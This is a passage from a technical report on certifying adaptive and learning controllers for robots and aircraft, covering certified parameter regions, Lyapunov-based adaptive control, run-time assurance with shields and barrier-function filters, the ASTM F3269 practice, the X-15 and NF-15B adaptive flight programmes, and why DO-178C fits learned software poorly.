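Step 3 needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. Whether the preferred action is safe can change abruptly, so SafeAdapt uses the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. Suppose a state has three safe actions and one unsafe one. If the safe actions together have more than 75%, at least one of them has more than 25% and the unsafe one has less than 25%, so the most probable action is safe. With M safe actions the threshold is M/(1 + M), and the method applies the highest threshold to every state. The robot must always take its most probable action, because sampling actions from the policy's probabilities could still select an unsafe one.

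The researchers tested SafeAdapt in two grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a grid to a goal without falling into holes, and the new task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples and avoids poisoned ones, and the new task moves the apples. The researchers compared SafeAdapt with EWC and with unrestricted training, over ten runs each. Before the update, the policies earned average rewards on the original tasks of 1.00 in Frozen Lake and 1.96 in Poisoned Apple.

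| World and method | Critical states with a safe choice | Safe runs, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
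| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, EWC made an unsafe choice in only 6% of the critical states, but 40% of its runs on the old map failed. In Poisoned Apple, every run was safe under all three methods, even though agents trained with two of them had forgotten how to act safely in some states. The runs never reached those states, so a regression test that repeated them would not have detected the forgetting.

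SafeAdapt's agent still avoided every poisoned apple in the original Poisoned Apple task, but it had forgotten much of the rest of the task, and its reward fell by more than half. An inspection robot updated this way might always keep a safe distance from people but skip half its measurements, because the certificate covers only the property that engineers specified.

Larger grids left less room for learning. On an 8 × 8 lake, SafeAdapt remained safe on the old map but reached the new goal in 88% of runs, compared with 100% for the other two methods. Under EWC, only 12% of runs on the old map were safe.

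SafeAdapt doesn't need a full model of how the world moves, but the engineer who writes U must know every step that could lead to harm. U also covers only the next step. That is enough on a grid, where an agent can stop at the edge of a hole, but a heavy robot at speed may have no safe action left several steps before a collision. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels from a shield, a run-time filter on actions, which could account for longer sequences.

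The list of states must also be finite and complete. That is practical for a 4 × 4 lake but not for a robot with a camera. Even if the camera has only 100 × 100 pixels and each is either black or white, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible images.

### Hazards that the certificate does not cover

In Frozen Lake, the network's input includes a marker for the current map, and the proof covers only states with the first map's marker. The agent learned about the new holes from rewards alone, and the certificate would not have stopped it from falling into them during or after training. If a new hole opened on the old map, U would be out of date and the certificate would still protect the wrong behaviour.

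A certified region can prevent a necessary correction. The robot in the speed example has to keep w at 1 or above to reach its charger. Suppose the maker later finds that children visit the building and that the robot's speed should not exceed 0.05 at d = 0.2. Then w would have to be at most 0.75, but clipping would keep it at 1 or above. Someone would have to withdraw the old requirement and certify a new region before the robot could learn to slow down.

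The approach also makes the clipping code and the stored limits safety-critical, since an error in either would let the network leave the region unnoticed. Both are small and do not change during learning, so engineers can verify them by ordinary methods.

### The older route through energy

Since the 1950s, control engineers have built machines that adjust their own parameters. They usually prove limits on how such a machine moves using a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. For example, a swinging pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still. If engineers can show that V falls wherever the machine is away from the desired state, they know the machine will reach that state, and they don't have to calculate its path.

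*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces how this idea entered the field. An adjustment rule developed at MIT in 1958 changed each parameter in whatever direction reduced the current error. This could make a system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. In the 1960s, researchers began to derive such rules from a Lyapunov function instead.

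The inspection robot's steering shows how this works. Let x be its distance from its line, in units of ten centimetres. A shifted load pushes it away from the line at a rate ax, where a is unknown, and the steering pulls it back at a rate θx, where θ is the gain. Writing ẋ for the rate of change of x gives ẋ = ax − θx. A gain of θ* = a + 1 would bring the robot smoothly back, but nobody knows a. Let V count both the distance and the error in the gain:

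V = x² + (θ − θ*)²

The rate of change of V is 2x²(a − θ) + 2(θ − θ*)θ̇. If the controller raises the gain at the rate θ̇ = x², which requires only the measured distance, the unknown a cancels out and V changes at the rate −2x². V therefore never grows, and the robot returns to its line.

Suppose a = 1 and the robot starts ten centimetres from the line with a gain of 0. It drifts out to about 14 centimetres before returning, because the gain takes time to build up. V falls throughout, as proved, but a robot in a corridor with 12 centimetres to spare would hit the wall. The gain settles at about 2.41, although θ* is 2. As Annaswamy and Fradkov explain, a controller learns the true parameters only if its inputs vary enough, and it can reach its goal without learning them.

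The proof assumes that the form of the equations describing the dynamics is known and only the constants are missing. It also assumes that some fixed controller setting would produce the desired behavior, which control engineers call a matching condition. The designer must know which way the steering acts, because if it were reversed, the same rule would push the robot away from its line ever faster. The simplest version also requires sensors for every variable that describes the machine's state.

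Small departures from these assumptions can matter. The rule θ̇ = x² can only raise the gain. In the ideal model, the gain stops rising when x reaches zero, but a noisy sensor never reports exactly zero, so the gain keeps creeping up. Eventually it may be so high that a slight motor delay, which the model left out, makes the robot oscillate. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes that complete proofs for the main digital methods arrived only at the end of the 1970s and assumed ideal conditions, and that critics soon pointed out the methods' weakness against noise and unmodelled behaviour.

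One remedy is to keep the parameter within fixed limits, much as clipping does with w. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013) proves that such limits keep a simple adaptive system bounded when the model omits dynamics of a specified class, and calculates the required limits.

Researchers now apply the method to neural networks. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) describes update rules derived from Lyapunov functions that adjust every layer of a deep network during operation. The analysis treats the network as a linear function of its weights near their current values. The error in that approximation grows with the square of the distance from the ideal weights, so the proof is less informative the more the network has to learn. In *Robust Adaptive Lyapunov-Based MPC for Nonlinear Systems*, Protoulis and Alexandridis (2026) use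 a small network to correct a quadcopter's model of its own motion. They prove that the tracking error shrinks to a region around zero, though not to zero itself, and test the controller in hardware-in-the-loop simulations, which connect real control hardware to a simulated aircraft.

### Expanding a safe region of states

Reinforcement learning has to try actions whose results it does not yet know. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use a Lyapunov function to decide which actions a machine can afford to try. Their algorithm maintains a region of attraction, a set of states from which the current policy always returns to its goal. It repeats four steps:

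1. It improves the policy, using a statistical model of the machine's motion that also states how uncertain each prediction is.
2. It finds the largest region in which V falls at every step, even under the worst prediction that the model considers plausible.
3. It picks the action it is most uncertain about, among those that will certainly leave the machine inside the region.
4. It tries that action and adds the result to the model.

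The region can grow as the model improves. If a new policy has a smaller region, the algorithm can go back to the previous policy.

The guarantee holds with a chosen probability and depends on assumptions about the machine. Its motion must have no sudden jumps, so that similar states and actions have similar results. The model's error estimates must be reliable everywhere, including in states the machine has never visited. The designer must also supply a Lyapunov function and a first policy that is safe near the goal. A collision or a sudden loss of wheel grip, which are among the events safety engineers worry about most, could break the first two assumptions.

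Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated pendulum balancing upright. The pendulum's motor was too weak to recover from a large tilt, and the algorithm's initial model assumed too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the safe region had grown considerably, and the pendulum never fell. To speed up learning, the researchers used narrower error margins than the theory requires, so their stated confidence applied to each state separately and not to all states at once.

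The check runs over a grid of states, which limits its use on machines with many variables. With 100 points per variable, a pendulum needs 10,000 grid points for its angle and speed. A drone with 12 variables for its position, orientation and motion would need 10²⁴. The researchers suggest using a fine grid only where necessary. They also note that the check need not run in real time, because the robot can keep using its last certified policy while the check runs.

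### Learning on physical robots in 2026

Physical robots can already learn quickly in operation. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026), a drone increased its speed from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second after about 100 seconds of learning in flight. When the researchers cut the tips off its propellers and added 60 grams of weight, the drone followed its course badly at first, then adapted to its new limits. The period before it adapted is a problem for certification, because a policy trained before the changes was still controlling the drone.

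A smaller set of adjustable parameters might be easier to certify. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) describes a drone that adapts a neural model of its motion by changing only 100 numbers, about 1% of the number of weights in the network. When the drone carried an extra 350 grams, which raised its mass by 35%, adaptation cut its tracking errors by up to about a quarter. Checking a range of values for each of 100 parameters is a far smaller problem than doing so for 10,000, though limiting the number of parameters does not by itself make their values safe.

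*SafeMind* (2026) reports that learned controllers for four-legged robots seldom have formal guarantees, and that penalties during training cannot ensure safety when the robot misjudges the ground or its sensors lag. The physical demonstration in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) used a much simpler machine, a cart that balances a pole. The policy ran on a small on-board computer, and a workstation updated it regularly during learning. The researchers had already certified a region of states from which the cart could recover, and the controller relied less and less on a safe prior policy as the learned one improved.

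*Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control* (2026) describes the most easily inspected design for a drone. Engineers prepare a finite library of gains, each proved to keep the hovering drone within a set of safe states, and the learning algorithm only chooses among them. A regulator could examine every entry, as with the gain tables aircraft already use, and the proof would hold however badly the algorithm chose. Like the other Lyapunov-style proofs, it would still depend on how well the equations describe the real drone. The algorithm also could never use a gain the engineers had left out.

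## Can a fixed safeguard make a learning controller acceptable?

A certified parameter region restricts what a robot can learn, whereas run-time assurance lets it learn anything but uses a fixed safeguard that can override the robot's actions.

The same arrangement already protects human pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with this case and explains that such a safeguard works the same way whether a person or a neural network is in control.

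### Braking while there is still room

A system with run-time assurance has four parts:

- A learning controller, which nobody has verified, proposes the next action.
- A monitor checks whether that action could lead to harm.
- A backup controller, which engineers have verified, offers a safe action such as braking.
- A switching rule determines which command reaches the motors.

The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent harm, so it has to keep the machine in states from which the backup can recover. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time.

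Suppose the inspection robot is driving at 1.5 metres per second (m/s) towards a person who is standing still. The monitor and brakes take 0.2 seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the robot at 2 m/s². With speed v, delay t and braking a, the stopping distance is

vt + v²/2a = 1.5 × 0.2 + 1.5²/(2 × 2) = 0.30 + 0.56 = 0.86 metres

A monitor that brakes at 0.9 metres leaves nearly 4 centimetres to spare. The calculation doesn't use the network's weights, so retraining cannot invalidate it unless the robot starts moving faster than the calculation assumes. The network controls the speed, and at 2 m/s the robot would need 1.4 metres, so the designers must either add a fixed speed limiter or make the trigger distance grow with speed.

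The switching rule must also cover the return to normal operation. If the learning controller regains control the moment the danger passes, the robot may switch rapidly back and forth between controllers. This is called chattering, and it can wear out the motors. Auto GCAS avoids this by holding its manoeuvre until the aircraft's path is clear of the ground.

### Switching, blocking or adjusting

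The braking robot uses the Simplex architecture, which replaces the learning controller's command completely. Engineers can calculate the trigger condition in advance, as above. The monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation and switch when the simulated path comes too close to a hazard, as Auto GCAS does. Simulation suits complicated machines, for which nobody can write down every recoverable state. But the further ahead the monitor predicts, the more an error in its model matters.

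A shield suits a machine that chooses among distinct actions. Engineers model the possible outcomes of each action, and a program calculates the probability that the action leads to harm. During operation, the shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold δ, and the learning controller chooses among the rest. Suppose the inspection robot works near a staircase on a slippery floor, and driving right beside the stairs carries a 0.5% risk of sliding down them. The shield allows this route if δ = 0.01 but blocks it if δ = 0.001, so the robot then has to keep further away.

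For continuous commands, such as speed or thrust, engineers can use a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) of the machine's state x that is zero or positive in safe states and negative elsewhere. A command u is acceptable if

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x)

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command and α is a positive constant. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall at all, so the machine cannot leave. A filter then selects the acceptable command closest to the one that the learning controller proposed.

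Suppose the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person at distance d, so h = d − 0.5. If it approaches at speed v, the condition becomes v ≤ α(d − 0.5). With α = 1 per second, the robot may drive at 1.5 m/s from 2 metres away but only at 0.5 m/s from 1 metre. If the network proposes 1.5 m/s at 1 metre, the filter reduces the speed to 0.5 m/s instead of stopping the robot. This version assumes that the speed can change instantly. When the command is an acceleration, engineers need a condition that also accounts for the current speed.

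*ContactRL* (2025) applies a similar filter to a robot arm whose job includes touching people. The filter limits the arm's kinetic energy by slowing it down without changing its direction. In simulations with a contact-force limit of 50 newtons, the learned policy alone could not guarantee safety once its actions included realistic random variation.

### Shields and filters in experiments

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents had to learn to cross a grid without slipping into lava. Agents with a shield earned high rewards early in training and had few accidents. An agent without one eventually earned a reasonable reward too, but it kept having accidents throughout training, so its reward did not show whether it was safe.

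Spacecraft docking is a harder test because the vehicle cannot simply brake. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, simulated a 12-kilogram spacecraft approaching another from nearly 10 kilometres away. Its speed limit in m/s was 0.2 + 0.0041r, where r is the distance in metres, so it could approach at 4.3 m/s from 1 kilometre away but only at 0.2 m/s on contact. The main controller was a conventional one that did not account for this limit and broke it when flying without a filter. Each of the four filters tested kept the spacecraft within its limits.

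The fastest filter to compute switched by a rule that the researchers had worked out in advance. The filter that adjusted commands with barrier functions took 3.25 times as long, and the two that simulated a backup manoeuvre took 11 and 13 times as long. One of those two also chattered. These differences in computing time matter on a spacecraft or small drone, where weight, power and radiation limit the choice of processor.

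Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) added a learning controller in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*. While the controller learned to fly around and inspect another spacecraft, a barrier-function filter enforced nine constraints on position, speed, orientation, temperature and power. Such constraints can conflict. For instance, turning the solar panels towards the Sun to charge the battery might overheat a component. If no command satisfies every constraint, the filter can relax those engineers have marked as less important, but the guarantee then no longer covers the relaxed constraints. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) reports laboratory demonstrations of this work, with drones in place of the spacecraft.

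*CarryOn* (2026) reports a test on a physical robot that had learned to move a carrot with nothing in the way. When the researchers added an obstacle, the robot completed the task without touching the obstacle in 0 of 20 attempts. With a shield that checked the geometry of each movement, it succeeded in all 20. With so few attempts, however, the failure rate with the shield could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

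Safeguards gave less complete protection in benchmark trials with more varied tasks. In the table below, *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) concerns robot arms, and *SAGE* (2026) concerns teams of robots that carry a load together. The success figures for *SAGE* include all completed tasks, while the other success figures include only tasks completed safely.

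| Trial | Unsafe outcomes without safeguard | With safeguard | Success without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CarryOn*, simulated tasks | 52.6% of runs | 6.1% of runs | 25.3% | 25.6% |
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* | 65.6% of runs | 27.3% of runs | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| *SAGE*, basic filter | 127.5 steps per 1,000 | 1.9 steps per 1,000 | 67.3% | 59.3% |

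The policy in the first row had trained on 19,664 demonstrations of safe behaviour, yet broke the safety rules in more than half of its runs. The shield prevented most of these violations, but safe completions hardly increased, so most of the runs it made safe must have ended with the task unfinished. Around moving hazards, the shielded arm still collided in over a quarter of runs, or in 13.2% when counting only recorded physical contact.

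A safeguard doesn't have to reduce performance permanently. In *SAGE*, success rose to 71.0% and collisions fell to 0.5 steps per thousand after the training was changed to suit the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) supports the view that a filter need not prevent optimal learning. Its ideal filter preserves the largest possible set of safe states, but its experiments use neural approximations that have no formal guarantee.

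In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce earlier results on safe reinforcement learning and found that some studies had given only their safe agents easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. Once they corrected such differences, almost all the improvements that these studies had attributed to their safety methods disappeared.

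### F3269, the aviation practice

The standards organisation ASTM has published a practice for building such safeguards into aircraft, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually known as F3269. It is mainly for drones but may also suit parts of crewed aircraft. The standard's term for the unverified part is the "complex function", which can be a neural network, commercial software that lacks aviation evidence, or even a human pilot.

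Besides a monitor, a switch and at least one backup, F3269 requires an input manager. This component checks that sensor data are plausible and consistent before the other safeguards use them. Designers must then define two limits:

- The predefined bounds mark the edge of safe operation. If the aircraft crosses them, the safeguard has failed.
- The trigger threshold lies inside those bounds and leaves the backup enough room to act.

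In the braking example, the bound is contact with the person and the threshold is 0.9 metres. Designers must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

The designers must also determine where the safeguards work. At each point in the aircraft's intended operation, at least one monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and at least one backup must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must add it or prohibit operation there.

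Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped write this edition, explain its reasoning in *ASTM F3269*. The safeguards need the same level of assurance that the complex function would need without them. If a fault in a learning autopilot could cause a crash, its monitor, switch and backup must all meet the strictest requirements. In one of their examples, an autopilot keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the safeguards switch to a recovery function. The pilot can also disconnect the autopilot and take over.

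F3269 warns designers not to use run-time assurance to compensate for a badly designed complex function. It also advises them to set an acceptable false-alarm rate and prevent chattering.

### Why this is the leading route to certification

With run-time assurance, the safety proof covers only the parts that do not learn. Hobbs and colleagues note that the proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when that controller changes. A maker could retrain its robots every night and keep the same braking calculation, brakes and switching code.

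Regulators can also assess the safeguards with familiar methods. A monitor with a few rules is small enough for model checking, and engineers can measure a brake's performance on a test track. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe the Simplex architecture as a near-term path to certification. ASTM says the 2021 edition allows makers to upgrade the complex function after initial certification with minimal changes to the approval.

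The safeguards have drawbacks, including extra parts that can fail and new openings for cyberattacks. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using them when a simple controller could do the job or when engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. They also expect designers to have some confidence in the main controller before adding a safeguard.

### When the sensors or the physical model are wrong

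The braking monitor may not prevent a collision on a wet floor, because its safety proof assumed a dry one. If the wet floor halves the robot's deceleration to 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.30 + 1.13 = 1.43 metres to stop. The monitor's code runs as proved and still triggers at 0.9 metres, so the robot hits the person at about 1 m/s.

The designers could set the trigger at 1.43 metres everywhere, but the robot would stop unnecessarily on dry floors. They would also have to allow for people walking towards the robot. On a dry floor, the robot takes 0.95 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1 m/s covers 0.95 metres in that time, so the monitor would have to act at 1.81 metres.

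Hobbs and colleagues recommend models that cover a range of possible behaviour, such as any braking rate between 1 and 2 m/s². More detailed physics can also help. *Shield-Loco* (2026) describes a filter for legged robots that uses a full physics simulator to predict whole-body collisions, while most comparable filters use simplified models. Neither approach helps with a condition the designers never considered, such as ice.

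Sensor errors can cause similar failures. If the sensor places the person 5 centimetres too far away, the robot brakes at a true distance of 0.85 metres and cannot quite stop in time, even on a dry floor. A faulty navigation unit could cause Auto GCAS to roll an aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground, so Auto GCAS has hardware and software checks for such faults. These checks, like those of F3269's input manager, can catch missing or impossible readings, but a reading that is wrong by 5 centimetres looks normal.

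The problem is greater if the monitor uses a neural network to find people in camera images. The safeguard then contains a learned part, and engineers again have difficulty proving what it will recognise. A laser scanner that measures distance directly would be easier to verify.

Other people and vehicles add further uncertainty. Baheri and colleagues guarantee the safety of their aviation design only if the monitor detects every violation in advance and the backup provably avoids it. They exclude intruding aircraft that the system can neither predict nor control, although a drone in shared airspace might well meet one.

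### When stopping is not safe

An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so its backup might be to circle in clear airspace. In the docking simulations, the backup steered the spacecraft into an elliptical path around its target, on which it could stay without using fuel. Spacecraft also have a safe mode, which a later section covers.

Such alternatives have to exist before the main controller fails. An aircraft low on fuel can't circle for long, and the damaged aircraft that Rushby considers may have no verified manoeuvre. Run-time assurance gives no guarantee in these cases. Designers can only keep the machine out of situations that lack a backup, and damage may make that impossible.

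The backup can also cause harm. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. For example, the system does not pull up during aerial refuelling, when a sudden manoeuvre could cause an accident. In the *SAGE* trials, the robots' payload drop rate was 37.4% with the basic filter and 20.8% after the improved training. A filter that prevents collisions may still leave people at risk from a falling load.

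False alarms also create risk by encouraging people to disable the safeguard. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. To find out when an intervention would feel justified, the developers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. They then designed the system to intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before recovery became impossible.

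Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in a factory. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, safeguards around a learned planner made a robot arm safer near a worker, but they sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely without them. The institute judged the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

With several backups, the safest action may be unclear. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also cross a geofence, one design that Hobbs and colleagues describe avoids the ground first, even if the aircraft then crosses the geofence. F3269 requires designers to set such priorities but doesn't prescribe the order. A single safeguard that covers both dangers might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it would be more expensive to develop.

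### Can a shield hide lost safe habits?

Anisimov and colleagues, who developed SafeAdapt, object that a shield doesn't certify the policy itself and may hide that the policy has forgotten how to behave safely.

A policy can also learn to rely on its safeguard. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents with different learning algorithms and safeguards, including some with no safeguard, and tested them with run-time assurance on and off. They conclude that training with run-time assurance always carries a risk of dependence. *Learning When to Act* (2026) includes an extreme case, in which the safeguard intervened on 80.6% of steps when one variant of the method controlled a simulated pendulum.

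This matters because no safeguard is perfect. Suppose the braking monitor misses one dangerous approach in 1,000. If the policy makes such an approach once every 1,000 hours, the robot will hit someone about once in a million hours. If nightly learning then changes the policy so that it makes a dangerous approach every hour, the robot will hit someone about once every 1,000 hours. The monitor has not changed, and the proof about its code still holds, but the robot now hits people 1,000 times as often. It could easily run for weeks before a collision revealed the change.

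The interventions, however, would reveal the change much sooner. To compare designs, Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring how often a safeguard acts and how much it alters the controller's commands. A maker could also use these measures to compare versions of a policy. If the monitor used to brake once every 1,000 hours and now brakes every hour, the maker can withdraw the update before anyone is hurt. The maker can also test each new version in simulation with the shield off, as Hamilton and colleagues did.

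A shield can also be combined with a certified parameter region. The region could preserve the most important safe behaviours while the shield covers situations outside the region's proof. For certification, the shield's main advantage is that the machine as a whole can be safe even if its policy is not. But that argument requires a limit on how often the policy creates danger, and counting the shield's interventions only partly measures this. If the monitor fails to detect a dangerous approach, the shield does not brake and the approach is not counted.

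## Which adaptive systems will aviation authorities approve?

Experimental aircraft have flown with self-adjusting controllers since the 1960s, but civil aviation authorities are preparing to approve only neural networks that stop learning before flight. Two NASA programmes, one of which had a fatal crash, help explain this caution.

### The X-15's self-adjusting controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. A control surface has much more effect in dense air than in thin air, so no single gain suited the aircraft's whole range of speeds and altitudes. Two of the three X-15s used fixed gains anyway. The third, the X-15-3, had a controller called the MH-96 that adjusted its own gains in flight.

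A high gain makes an aircraft respond quickly, but too high a gain makes it oscillate. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, explain how the MH-96 kept its gains as high as it could without causing instability:

1. It filtered its own commands to pick out oscillations at about half a cycle per second, the frequency at which its designers expected instability.
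2. It compared the size of these oscillations with a fixed threshold.
3. If they exceeded the threshold, it lowered the gain. Otherwise it raised the gain.

Engineers did not have to prepare a table of gains for every flight condition. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, and its advantage was clearest during re-entry.

On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up in flight and its pilot died. Dydek and colleagues take the sequence of events from NASA's history of the programme:

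1. At 85,000 feet, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded the controls, and the pilot switched to backups.
2. The aircraft rocked its wings too far in a planned manoeuvre, and its heading began to drift.
3. At its peak of 266,000 feet, it was pointing 15 degrees to the right. The drift continued during the descent, and the aircraft entered a spin at five times the speed of sound.
4. At 118,000 feet, the pilot recovered from the spin, but the aircraft was now diving upside down.
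5. The MH-96 began a steady oscillation that prevented any further recovery.
6. The aircraft broke apart at about 65,000 feet, under forces of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways.

In this account, the emergency began with an electrical fault, and the adaptive controller's clearest failure came near the end. Dydek and colleagues, who simulated the flight, attributed more of the crash to the controller. They had no flight recordings from the crash, so they assumed that the disturbance had removed 80% of the effect of the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted, paused at about 15 degrees, spun and oscillated much as the real one had, but it never came out of the spin, as the real one did. In their explanation, the MH-96 could change its gains, but not by enough to control an aircraft that now behaved so differently from the model used to design it. The similarities make this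 explanation plausible, though another fault might have produced similar motions.

The researchers then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that had a Lyapunov proof of stability. It added bounded adjustments to a fixed controller and accounted for how far the control surfaces could move. The simulated aircraft completed its flight despite the same failure. Dydek and colleagues conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller, but one simulated failure cannot establish that. The new controller also used more measurements than the MH-96, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the features that made a proof possible.

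The accident is still a strong argument for such proofs. The MH-96 had flown many times with great success, but engineers could not learn from those flights how it would behave after a control surface lost most of its effect.

### Neural networks that learned on an F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System used neural networks on a modified F-15 fighter to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. In 2006, the network learned in real time while the flight control system introduced failures, according to *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*.

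Larson, Burken and colleagues, in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, describe the design. One part of the controller worked out how the aircraft should respond to the pilot's stick. Another used a model of the aircraft to calculate the necessary surface movements, and a conventional feedback loop corrected the remaining errors. The networks learned patterns in those errors and added corrections of their own. Their weights W changed at the rate

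Ẇ = −G(Z·B + L·|Z|·W)

Here Z measures the error in the aircraft's response, B contains the network's processed inputs, and G sets the speed of learning. The term with L pulls the weights towards zero, which helps keep them from growing too large. As the corrections improve, Z shrinks and learning slows.

The pilot could select two kinds of failure from a cockpit display. One froze the left stabilator, half of the movable horizontal tail, at up to four degrees from its normal position, so a pitch command had about half its usual effect. The other made the aircraft less stable by changing how the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow.

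Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that, for the canard failure, adaptation improved the stability margins, which measure how much further an aircraft's behaviour could change before it became unstable. Adaptation gave mixed results for the frozen stabilator. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, found that the aircraft generally responded better in pitch with adaptation but tended towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which a pilot's corrections keep the aircraft rocking from side to side. A test that measured only pitch would have missed the roll problem.

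Before these flights, NASA ran the same test case on the networks' original design model, the code generated from it, and the flight hardware connected to a simulator. Engineers also wrote a pass-or-fail test for each requirement. In one piloted simulation without any failure, several yaw weights kept growing throughout each test, but they stayed small and had only minor effects. Larson and colleagues later fed the simulator the pilot's recorded inputs from one flight with a frozen stabilator and found that it predicted the aircraft's motion well.

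The networks ran on a single processor with no backup, and a fault could drive a control surface rapidly to one side and hold it there. NASA therefore supplemented testing with monitors in the flight control computers that could disconnect the networks and return to conventional control. The pilot required that this never change the vertical acceleration by more than 2 g.

The original monitor disconnected the networks when the aircraft exceeded set limits on its motion. In one simulated fault it acted at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. NASA then developed a "floating limiter", which checks the network's command before the aircraft has time to respond:

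1. The limiter places a window around the current command, and the window follows the command slowly.
2. The command can change as fast as the control surfaces can move while it stays inside the window.
3. If the command keeps moving in one direction, it reaches the edge. The limiter then slows it down and tells the network to stop learning.
4. If the command stays at the edge for between 0.1 and 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the limiter disconnects the network.

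| Simulated fault | Peak vertical acceleration without floating limiter | With floating limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme pitch command | 10.5 g | 2.3 g |
| Extreme command after a canard failure | 11 g | 2.5 g |
| Extreme command with a frozen stabilator | 8.5 g | 2.5 g |

In the canard case, the limiter also kept the load on the forward fuselage well below 80% of its design limit, compared with over 200% without the limiter.

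In a few simulations of the largest failures, the limiter disconnected the networks almost as soon as they engaged. Severe damage calls for large, rapid corrections, which can resemble a fault, so a damaged aircraft could lose its adaptive controller when that controller is most needed. This was acceptable on the F-15 because the aircraft was undamaged and conventional control was still available, but a badly damaged airliner might have no adequate fallback.

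### Why DO-178C fits learned software badly

NASA could accept these risks on a research aircraft with a test pilot. For civil aircraft, developers usually follow DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011 as the main guidance for airborne software. They first assign the software a design assurance level based on the worst effect its failure could have. The levels run from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). More severe levels require more rigorous evidence.

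Much of this evidence depends on traceability. If the inspection robot must stop above dose R2, an auditor can trace that requirement through the design to the line of code that compares the reading with R2, and to the test of that line. The auditor can also work backwards from the code to find functions that no requirement calls for. A neural network trained to stop at high doses may have thousands of weights, none of which corresponds to the requirement. The FAA explains in its roadmap that requirements can be traced only as far as the network, because the designer cannot derive the weights from higher-level requirements or justify them individually.

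The usual measure of test coverage is also uninformative for neural networks. Testers of conventional software check that they have exercised every part of the code, including rarely used branches. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. That test shows almost nothing about how the network responds to other inputs.

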